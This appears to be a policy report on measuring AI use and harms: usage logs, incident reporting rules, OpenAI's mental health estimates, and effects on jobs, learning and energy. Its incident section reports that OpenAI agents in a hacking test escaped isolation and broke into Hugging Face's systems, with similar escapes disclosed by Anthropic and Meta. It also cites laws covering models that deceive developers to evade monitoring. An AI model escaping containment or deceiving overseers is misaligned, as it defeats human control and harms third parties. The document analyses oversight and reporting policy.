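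According to Webull, Imperial College London audited the privacy of the process, and Anthropic acknowledged that its system made the research slower and required more staff and resources. The pilot let outside groups choose the questions and publish answers that Anthropic might not have looked for. But Anthropic chose the groups and ran the software, so the groups still had to trust that Anthropic had drawn the sample properly.

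An even bigger limitation is that a log records a request but not its consequences. If someone asks for a cover letter, the developer can't see whether they sent it or got the job. A log also doesn't reliably show who is asking. Managers made up 23 percent of respondents to Anthropic's survey, but management tasks accounted for only 4 percent of Claude sessions, probably because managers use Claude for tasks other than management.

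How often people use AI for a task is also a poor guide to how much the task matters. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* describes a November 2026 study of 207,049 sessions. Data analysis made up about a third of researchers' Claude sessions, but the scientists Anthropic surveyed rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results.

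### Other ways to get the data

WildChat is a public dataset of about a million conversations from people who let their chats be recorded and published in exchange for free access to ChatGPT models. Anyone can reanalyze the conversations, which makes the dataset useful for checking methods. Chatterji and colleagues used it to test their classifiers without reading ChatGPT users' messages. But people who know their conversations will be published may avoid private subjects, and the free service attracted particular kinds of use. Tamkin and colleagues found many requests for image-generation prompts in WildChat, a pattern they did not see on Claude.ai.

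Researchers can also ask users directly. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer asked Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes, fears and experiences. One respondent said Claude had helped find the right diagnosis after nine years of wrong ones, and another said their employer had replaced them with AI. Usage logs might not include either event. But nobody checked these accounts, and people with strong feelings may have been more likely to take part.

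Volunteers in a user panel let researchers record what they do across many services, including what they do after getting an answer. In March 2025, 900 US adults shared their web browsing with the Pew Research Center. They clicked on an ordinary search result after 8 percent of Google searches that showed an AI summary, compared with 15 percent of searches that didn't. The two groups of searches may have differed in other ways, so the summaries may not explain the whole gap. Panels are also too small to study rare events. If one person in 10,000 has a certain bad experience each year, a panel of 900 will usually include nobody who has had it.

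Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers obtain a company's internal data even if the company would prefer not to share it. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence, funding and data security, and whether the project concerns systemic risks in the EU. If the regulator approves, it asks the company to hand over the data. Researchers have been able to use this procedure since October 29, 2025.

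Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies only to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It can cover AI features inside a designated service such as Google Search, but it doesn't automatically cover a popular chatbot. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025. At the end of 2025, the Commission was still considering whether to designate it. Without a designation, researchers have no right to ChatGPT's data under Article 40, and a designation limited to search might leave out most private conversations.

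### A minimum set of usage statistics

Developers could make their records far more useful by reporting the same few statistics in the same way. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that other areas of responsible AI, such as fairness and privacy, also lack the standardized data needed to track progress. The Transparency Index's criteria already include disclosure of several of the statistics in the table below, including the amount of use, its distribution across countries and how often a company enforces its rules.

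| Statistic | Common form |
|---|---|
| Amount of use | Monthly accounts, conversations, messages and tokens, separately for consumer, business and developer products |
| Users | Accounts by country and, where known, by age group |
| Purpose | Shares for work, study and personal use, and for a fixed list of about 20 topics plus "other" |
| Delegation | Shares of requests for information and for finished work; median number of human messages per task |
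| Sensitive subjects | Conversations about health, law, money and elections, with noise added to the counts |
| Enforcement | Refusals, warnings and account suspensions, by type of misuse |
| Method | Sampling dates, excluded groups, definitions, classifier error rates and privacy rules |

Growth in the "other" category would be a sign that the list of topics was out of date. Publishing all four measures of usage would let researchers see whether a trend came from more people using AI or from heavier use by the same people.

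To make the shares comparable, every developer could run its classifier on the same few thousand WildChat conversations, which people had labeled by hand, and publish the resulting values of s and f. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the true share:

π = (reported share − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a developer reports that 3 percent of conversations concern health, and that its classifier, when tested on WildChat, catches 90 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. The corrected share is (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 2.2 percent. This is approximate, because the classifier may make different mistakes on the developer's own conversations. An auditor could measure those mistakes by checking a random sample of the conversations at the developer's offices, under the confidentiality rules that protect other sensitive evidence.

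Developers such as IBM and Writer can't see how their models are used once a customer runs them, so business customers would have to supply some of the figures. For models with public weights, it may be impossible to get these figures, because when people run such a model on their own computers, nobody else has a log of what they ask.

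## Reports of incidents and harm

An incident report, unlike a usage record, begins with a harm or a near miss and traces it back to the AI system. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) was written for the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

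### What a useful report records

To help prevent a similar incident, a reader needs to know which system and version was involved, what people were using it for, whom it harmed and how, what caused the incident, and what the developer has changed. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is well documented, but the first public account left many gaps. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists questions that remained open that month.

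| Subject | What OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model | How their safeguards differed from those of public models |
| Use | An internal test of hacking ability, with some safety filters off | The agents' instructions and incentives |
| Harm | A break-in to another company's systems | Whether any of the harm was continuing |
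| People affected | Hugging Face | How quickly OpenAI warned those affected |
| Cause | The agents escaped isolation through an unknown software flaw | How hard it was to escape, and whether OpenAI had seen warning signs |
| Correction | Few details | How OpenAI stopped the agents, and what it would change before restarting |

The gaps affect what other developers should learn. If the test environment was badly built, they should check their own security. If the agents escaped a well-built environment, better security of the same kind may not be enough.

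The OECD's common reporting framework has 29 criteria, which Perset and colleagues selected from 88 in four existing systems. Only seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, details of the person reporting, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. People are more likely to finish a short form, but the date, the affected groups, the developer, and the system's name and version are all optional, so a valid report might be useless for comparing two models.

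### Where reports come from

At the AI Incident Database, people review each submission before adding it. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor instead searches reputable news outlets automatically, and the OECD planned to let anyone submit reports as well. Databases that rely on the news reflect what journalists choose to cover, and journalists usually don't report another scam that uses a cloned voice once such scams are common.

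Governments also collect reports that the public never sees. California has a portal where developers and members of the public can report certain incidents confidentially, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page from the state's emergency services office (Cal OES).

Lawsuits can reveal evidence that a developer would not publish. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Their complaint quoted his conversations with ChatGPT and alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. A complaint gives only one side's account, and families who don't sue leave no such record. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that the company's safeguards could break down and said it was working to keep them reliable in long conversations. It also said that the classifier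 that decides what to block sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

### OpenAI's mental health estimates

Only the developer can look for signs of harm across all of a chatbot's conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates for three kinds of distress. The numbers of people in the table assume 800 million weekly users, the total implied by the figure of 560,000 in City AM's *ChatGPT*.

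| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs, so adding them up could count the same person more than once. The share of messages in the second row also includes less explicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

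To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem, asked outside clinicians to review its definitions, and measured how often those signs appeared in real conversations. It warned that its system has to allow some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, and that small changes in method can greatly change the result.

The post doesn't give the system's error rates, which greatly affect estimates of such rare events. If the system flags 80 percent of users who show signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the others, a reported share of 0.07 percent corresponds to about 600,000 real cases a week. If it instead wrongly flags 5 in 10,000, the same share corresponds to about 200,000.

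Even a perfect count of users showing signs of mental distress would not tell us how many people ChatGPT had harmed. OpenAI points out that mental distress exists in every society, so some users would show these signs whatever the chatbot did. Some of them may have asked ChatGPT for help before they asked anyone else.

OpenAI also reported that a model update led to 65 to 80 percent fewer responses that fell short of its guidelines. It didn't say how common such responses had been, so a 65 percent reduction could mean a fall from 20 percent of responses to 7 percent, or from 2 percent to 0.7 percent. Clinicians who compared more than 1,800 responses found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from an older one, GPT-4o, but they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

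Steven Adler, who once led product safety work at OpenAI, objected in the New York Times that the company had published no figures for earlier months, so readers could not tell whether the problem was growing. He wanted regular reports, perhaps every quarter. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reported other experts' warnings that chatbots can encourage dependence and reinforce harmful patterns of thought, especially in people with a history of mental illness.

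OpenAI promised to add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests of new models. Those tests use deliberately difficult conversations, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* cautions that their error rates don't represent ordinary use. The tests can show whether a new model answers better, but not whether fewer users are in distress. OpenAI also warned that its later measurements might not be comparable with the October figures. It could make them comparable by applying the old and new methods to the same month's data.

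### What developers have to report

California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which all three define in the same way:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
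- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The threshold for a catastrophic risk is the same as in Illinois, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. New York's original 2025 law set the number at 100 people, but the amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same threshold as the other two states. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment in March 2026, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

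The EU's AI Act uses a broader term, "serious incident", which covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act requires reports without undue delay, and the voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines for them.

| | Who must report | How fast | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
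| California, since January 2026 | Any developer of a model above 10^26 operations | 15 days after discovery | A yearly anonymous summary, from January 2027 |
| New York, from January 2027 | The same | 72 hours after it has good reason to believe an incident occurred | A yearly anonymous summary, from January 2028 |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | The same | 72 hours, as in New York | A yearly anonymous summary, by January 2029 |
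| European Union | Developers of models with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on severity | No routine publication of reports |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and all three exempt the reports from public records laws. New York requires frontier developers of any size to report, but the penalty for failing to report applies only to those with revenue above $500 million. The engrossed Illinois bill limits its penalty in the same way.

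Californian and EU reports also differ in content. A Californian report needs little more than the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, according to AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A report under the EU Code should cover the chain of events, the harm, the people affected, the model's role, the corrections and a root cause analysis, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The developer must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

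The Hugging Face break-in was the first major test of California's law. An official from the state's emergency services office told an August hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and those did not trigger the law either. The state's first yearly summary may therefore omit the break-in, the best-known AI incident of 2026.

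Arnold and Llerena consider the clause on deception circular. Before a developer knows whether it must report, it has to decide whether a model deceived it and whether catastrophic risk has increased, which are questions an investigation is meant to answer. They would require developers to report theft of a model or loss of control even if nobody was hurt. Developers could send a brief notice first and the details later, which would limit the burden of reporting. More reports would also mean more trivial ones, and a small state office might struggle to pick out the important cases.

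Most everyday harms are outside the state laws, and some are outside the EU's rules as well.

| Invented event | Three state laws | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No | Yes, under the Code |
| A chatbot's replies contribute to one user's suicide | Probably not | Probably, if the developer learns of it |
| A hiring tool built on a model rejects older applicants | No | Possibly, as a breach of fundamental rights |
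| Scammers use a model to take $200 each from 10,000 people | No | Probably not |
| A user gives up friends for a chatbot but doesn't become ill | No | No |
| Pupils let a chatbot write their essays and learn less | No | No |

The scam caused $2 million in total losses, far below the state threshold. People directed the model, so it didn't act without human oversight. The last two cases have no clear moment at which an incident occurs.

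The *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, an Illinois bill by state representative Didech, would extend incident reporting to large chatbot providers. But broader reporting rules don't help if the criteria for escalating reports are poor. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding which incidents need escalation and tests them on ten cases, including cyberattacks and psychological harm. It identifies patterns in the design of such criteria that cause people to miss incidents systematically. Ten cases are too few to measure how often these weaknesses matter.

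### Why counts are not rates

If a database lists 40 incidents in a year for a chatbot with 800 million users and 10 for a chatbot with 20 million, the first has 0.05 incidents per million users and the second has 0.5, ten times the rate. Comparing only the counts would make the first look four times as dangerous.

A rate needs a denominator, such as the number of users or conversations, and developers seldom publish comparable totals. The choice of denominator also changes the result. In OpenAI's figures, signs of emotional attachment appeared for about 1 in 670 weekly users and in 1 in 3,300 messages. The rate per user is more useful for planning mental health services, and the rate per message for estimating how many messages a human reviewer would have to read.

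A trend in incident counts can mislead. If reported incidents double in a year while use triples, reported incidents per use fall by a third. The actual rate could still have risen if people became less willing to report incidents.

### Estimating what nobody reported

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method can estimate the number of incidents missing from two lists. Let n1 and n2 be the lengths of the lists, m the number of incidents on both, and N the true total. If the lists are independent, the first list should contain about the same share of the second list's incidents as of all incidents:

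m / n2 ≈ n1 / N, so N ≈ n1 × n2 / m

In a hypothetical example, one list has 400 incidents, another has 300, and 60 are on both. The first list therefore contains 20 percent of the second list's incidents. If it also contains 20 percent of all incidents, there are 400 / 0.2, or 2,000, in total. The two lists together have 640 different incidents, so about 1,360 are on neither. Chance alone could easily make the estimated total wrong by 400 in either direction.

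The estimate is too low if both lists draw on the same press coverage. Suppose there were 5,000 incidents, newspapers covered 2,000 of them, and each list is a random selection from those 2,000. The expected overlap is 400 × 300 / 2,000, or 60, so the formula again gives 2,000, which is the number of incidents newspapers covered and excludes the other 3,000. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both depend heavily on news reports, so comparing them would have this problem. A better second list would come from hospitals, consumer complaints or a survey of the public.

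Poor records instead make the estimate too high. If a researcher failed to recognize 20 of the 60 shared incidents because the reports named no product or date, m would fall to 40 and the estimate would rise to 3,000. This is another reason to make those details mandatory.

### What aviation and medicine did

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the mountain. Their airline warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

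The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report their own mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and publishes warnings and lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration can punish them, but it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents, but it gives pilots a strong reason to report, because a report can protect their license.

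The system misses whatever people don't notice or choose not to report, and NASA warns against using the number of reports it receives to estimate how common a problem is.

Reporting of side effects from medicines grew after thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects around 1960. Doctors and patients can report a suspected side effect without proving that the drug caused it. In the United States, manufacturers must report serious and unexpected cases to the regulator within 15 days. But Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94 percent of side effects went unreported.

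Regulators can still find warning signs by comparing reports with one another, and the same method could be applied to AI. If 50 of 1,000 reports about one chatbot mentioned delusions, compared with 90 of 9,000 reports about all the others, delusions would be five times as common in reports about the first chatbot (5 percent versus 1 percent). This comparison doesn't require a count of users, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot causes more delusions. A widely reported lawsuit about delusions could produce the same pattern by prompting that chatbot's users to report them.

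A reporting system for AI could borrow from both. Engineers who see a near miss, such as an agent escaping its test environment, need to be able to report it to a body that can't punish them or their employer for an honest mistake. Users, families and doctors need a simple form, and developers should be required to pass on serious complaints. A report button in the chatbot could automatically attach the model version, which users rarely know, and let them choose to share the conversation with investigators.

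Learning from incidents and holding companies responsible for them can conflict. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies seven choices in designing a reporting system, including its policy goal. Confidentiality and immunity bring in more reports to learn from, but victims and the public need to see what happened if companies are to be held responsible. Aviation partly addresses this by keeping accidents out of its confidential system, and AI regulators could likewise limit immunity to events that harmed nobody. AI engineers would have less to gain from immunity than pilots do, because they have no license to protect.

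Even a good reporting system is poor at detecting an increase in a problem that is already common. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a clinical trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Heart attacks are common among older people, so a doctor whose older patient had one had little reason to suspect the painkiller. Loneliness, depression and falling grades are also common, and a parent or teacher may have no reason to connect any one case with a chatbot. To find such effects, researchers have to compare people who use AI with similar people who don't.

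## Measuring effects on work, learning and resources

To establish an effect on society, researchers need a measure of AI use, a measure of the outcome, and an estimate of what would have happened without AI. The estimate is the hardest part because nobody can observe the same workforce with and without AI at the same time, so researchers usually rely on a comparison group.

### Comparing changes

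Suppose that in the three years after chatbots arrive, a country's employment of junior translators falls from 10,000 to 9,200, or 8 percent. Over the same period, employment of care assistants, who use little AI, rises from 20,000 to 20,400, or 2 percent. The difference-in-differences estimate of AI's effect is

(change in the exposed group) − (change in the comparison group)

The estimate here is −8 − 2, or −10 percentage points. If the number of translators had grown at the same rate as the number of care assistants, there would be 10,200 translators, so the estimate implies a shortfall of 1,000 jobs.

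This assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without AI. If translators had already been falling behind care assistants by 2 points a year because of older translation software, 6 of the 10 points would have happened anyway. Researchers check for such a difference by comparing the two groups' trends in earlier years. Similar trends support the assumption but can't prove it.

The estimate is also wrong if AI affects the comparison group. Suppose the 400 extra care assistants would all otherwise have become translators. Without AI, employment of care assistants would not have grown, so the true effect on translators is −8 percent and the estimate is too large.

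### From code to software

Programming is an unusually good subject for such studies because programmers leave dated records of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They used confidential records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, to see who used GitHub's AI tools and when, and they identified users of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex from traces left in public projects.

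Demirer and colleagues matched each AI user with a programmer who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier. They avoided comparing AI users with other programmers in the same week because programmers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately. But with this method, any other change between the two years could look like an effect of AI.

People may also try a new tool just as they start a big project, which would make the tool's effect look larger than it is. In the 11 weeks before adoption, the two groups' activity followed similar trends. The researchers also applied the same method to two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on the number of commits, which are saved batches of changes. Adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by a lasting rise of about 23 percent. Adopting interactive AI agents, which write and edit code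 alongside a programmer, was followed by a rise of 109 percent, far more than this bias seems able to explain.

The gains were largest for writing code, declined nearly steadily through the stages in between, and were much smaller for releasing software. The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A pull request is a proposed change that other programmers can review, and a release is a version published for people to use.

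| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

The study's headline figures are a 180 percent increase in coding activity and a 30 percent increase in releases. The 180 percent figure is the sum of the increases in commits from autocomplete (36 percent), interactive agents (109 percent) and agents that work on their own (34 percent). The 30 percent figure is the sum of the 10 and 20 percent in the last row. The autocomplete users adopted their tool in 2022 and the agent users in 2025, so no single group of programmers had a measured gain of 180 percent.

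These figures are also averages of individual percentage changes. If one programmer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55 percent, but their combined output rises by only 11 percent. With interactive agents, the least active quarter of programmers gained 217 percent and the most active quarter 62 percent, so total output probably rose by less than the average gain.

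Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, this stage's output grows by a factor

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

θ measures how heavily the stage depends on the previous one, and ρ depends on how easily more of the previous stage's output can replace human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and ρ = −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the formula predicts a 54 percent increase in files changed, close to the measured 51 percent. Applying the formula four more times gives a 9 percent increase in releases, compared with the measured 10 percent. Because the researchers chose the two values to fit these results, the close match isn't independent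 evidence for the model. If A were infinite, G would be 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59, so under this model even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 59 percent unless reviewing also became faster.

The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But each month's new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than before, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79 to 86 percent. Downloads of new Android apps were also roughly flat. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have time for more apps. This evidence is weaker than that on coding because there is no comparison group of app stores without AI. The study also misses software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

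### How many people use AI at work?

Few occupations leave records as detailed as programming does, so most figures on AI at work come from surveys, whose results differ widely. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in December that 25.0 percent of US business establishments used AI, according to Census Bureau data. But according to Gallup, 53 percent of US employees used AI in their jobs as of August 2026.

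*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI last winter, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. The figures differ because the first counts a café with four staff the same as a bank with 40,000.

The surveys also ask about different periods. The Census Bureau asks whether a business used AI in the past two weeks, while Gallup's 53 percent includes people who use it only a few times a year. In Gallup's survey, 32 percent of employees said they used AI at least a few times a week, including 16 percent who used it daily.

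The person who answers a survey for a business may not know whether its staff use AI. The working paper found that workers sometimes use AI in firms that have not formally adopted it. Employees, in turn, don't always know whether their employer has adopted AI. In *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026), 47 percent of employees said their organization had integrated AI tools, and one in five didn't know.

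A change in survey wording can look like growth in AI use. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the survey used to ask about AI "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. Since November 2025 it has asked about AI "in any business function", so combining the old and new figures in one series would overstate growth. Under the new wording, use was between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026, and the later rise to 25 percent is better evidence of growth than a comparison across the two wordings.

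Surveys are less informative about effects. In May, 65 percent of employees in organizations that had adopted AI told Gallup that it had improved their productivity. A programmer who writes twice as much code could honestly agree, even if their company releases hardly any more software.

### Payroll records and young workers

Payroll records show whom companies employ without relying on anyone's opinion of AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a large payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of each occupation's tasks language models could affect.

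Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three, a difference of 21 percentage points. The paper's headline figure is 19 percent because employment in the most exposed groups was 19 percent below the level it would have reached if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and overall employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent. The gap among young workers came from reduced hiring, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs.

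Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these as descriptive facts and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. There are several reasons for caution.

Exposed and less exposed occupations followed different trends even before ChatGPT. Exposed jobs gained about 13 points on the others by mid-2020, early in the pandemic, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that decline, complete by late 2022, only reversed the earlier gain. Exposed jobs then kept falling further behind for more than three years, which a return to normal alone would not explain.

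Exposed jobs are also more likely to require a degree. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups fell from 18 to 9 points. The 9-point estimate is better if something other than AI damaged the job market for graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI mainly replaces knowledge people learn at college, adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect, and the 18-point estimate is better.

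The firms in the sample are larger than average, and all of them had to exist throughout the period. The gap between 2022 and 2024 was 13 points in the payroll data but only about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a national government survey, where the margin of error included zero.

Some critics propose other causes. Using online professional profiles and job postings, Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and weaker hiring of junior staff. But in the payroll data, adjusting for remote work narrows the gap only from 18 to 15 points, and adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates hardly changes it. *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cites a study by Tucker, which found that early-career hiring in exposed industries fell right after ChatGPT appeared, although some of the decline may have begun earlier.

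The strongest evidence that AI played a role comes from Anthropic's usage records. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly ask Claude to do a task for them, and did not show the same pattern where people mainly use it for help. There is good evidence that these firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, but AI could account for anywhere from a small share of the decline to most of it. As with the translators, some young people may have taken less exposed jobs instead, which would widen the measured gap.

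### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to Lichtenberg. The bank's model estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. The layoff count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, so it misses the reduced hiring that explains the gap in the payroll records.

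The counts also depend on what employers choose to say. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 announced cuts that employers linked to AI in May, but only 1,265 in October. In November employers announced 75,321 cuts in total (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026) and attributed 28 percent of them, or about 21,000, to AI (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). That is more than 16 times October's figure, but AI's ability to replace workers did not grow that much in a month. A few large announcements can dominate a monthly count, and a company may prefer to cite automation rather than weak sales.

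Official notices, by contrast, can understate automation's role in layoffs. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers that file advance notice of a mass layoff whether automation was a cause. Bloomberg reported early in 2026 that none of the roughly 160 companies that had filed by then had said yes. An employer gains little by saying yes and may attract bad publicity.

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter. They would report how many people they had laid off substantially because of AI, how many they had hired or retrained because of it, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled because of it. The vacancy figure would be particularly useful because layoff counts omit these jobs. But employers would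 still have to judge the cause themselves, so two companies that made the same cuts could report different numbers.

It would be better to collect facts and let researchers estimate the cause. The missing dataset would track the same employers over time, recording how much they use AI and how many people they hire in each occupation. Developers have data on how much their business customers use AI, payroll companies have job titles, and state unemployment insurance offices have almost everyone's wages but usually not their occupations. The Census Bureau could link its survey answers to employment records under its existing confidentiality rules. States could add occupation to the wage reports that employers already file, though employers would have to update their payroll software and classify every job. Developers would resist identifying their customers, so they would probably need to send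 usage figures directly to a statistical agency that could not publish them by company.

### Learning

The effects of AI are easier to study in schools than in labor markets, because researchers can decide at random who gets it. In a trial published in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. They randomly assigned classes to practice mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave hints designed with teachers' help, or with only their books and notes. All the students then took an exam without AI.

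During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher than those with only books, and students with the tutoring version scored 127 percent higher. On the exam, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had used only books. The tutoring group did about as well as the book group. Measuring only the practice scores would have made both chatbots appear to greatly improve learning.

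Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much to begin with, so the result is good evidence of a causal effect. But the trial covered one school, four sessions and a model from 2023, so it does not show what happens to students who use a newer chatbot for years.

The fall in US computer science enrollment is much weaker evidence, although it involves far more students. Undergraduate enrollment in computer and information science fell by more than 12 percent in fall 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse data reported by Business Standard. Total undergraduate enrollment rose slightly, so a general shortage of students doesn't explain the fall. But the subject had grown unusually fast beforehand, technology companies had cut hiring when interest rates rose, and some students may have moved to new AI or data science degrees that are counted under other subjects.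 Changes in visa policy could also matter, especially for graduate programs. Even if fear of AI drove students away, the figures would reflect students' expectations about AI's effect on jobs, which may differ from its actual effect.

A difference-in-differences study could compare computer science with subjects that have similar students but less exposure to AI, such as civil engineering. The comparison would be imperfect because students who give up computer science may choose civil engineering instead, which would enlarge the comparison group.

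Researchers studying learning lack a dataset that links each student's use of AI to later results on tests taken without AI. Developers hold the conversations, while schools and state education departments hold the test results. Federal law restricts the release of student records, children need their parents' consent, and a student may use a school chatbot in class and a private account at home. Education departments could avoid most of these problems by introducing AI tutors in randomly chosen schools first and in the rest a year later. They could then compare the two groups' average results without seeing anyone's conversations. The main burden would be extra supervised tests, and some schools would have to wait for the tutors.

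### Energy and water

To measure the energy an AI request uses, an engineer divides the electricity the machines consume by the number of requests they process. The result depends on which machines the engineer includes.

Suppose ten servers each draw 6 kilowatts and together answer 360,000 requests an hour. In that hour they use 60,000 watt-hours, or about 0.17 watt-hours per request. Two spare servers kept on for sudden demand draw 3 kilowatts each, and cooling and other overhead add 10 percent, which brings the total to 72,600 watt-hours, or about 0.20 per request. If training the model took 50 gigawatt-hours and the model answers 500 billion requests before it is replaced, training adds another 0.1 watt-hours per request. The resulting figure of about 0.30 still omits the energy used to manufacture the hardware.

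Google published unusually detailed energy figures for its Gemini app in August 2025. The active AI chips used 0.10 watt-hours for the median text request. Including the rest of each server, idle machines and overhead raised the total to 0.24 watt-hours. Neither figure includes training. The table compares the 0.24 watt-hour figure with others from the same year.

| Source | Request | Watt-hours | Basis |
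|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Median Gemini text request | 0.24 | Measurements in its own data centers |
| OpenAI's Sam Altman | Average ChatGPT query | 0.34 | No method given |
| Epoch AI, a research institute | Typical GPT-4o query | About 0.3 | Outside estimate from assumed hardware and length |
| Jegham and colleagues, university researchers | Short GPT-4o query | About 0.4 | Outside estimate from response speed and assumed hardware |

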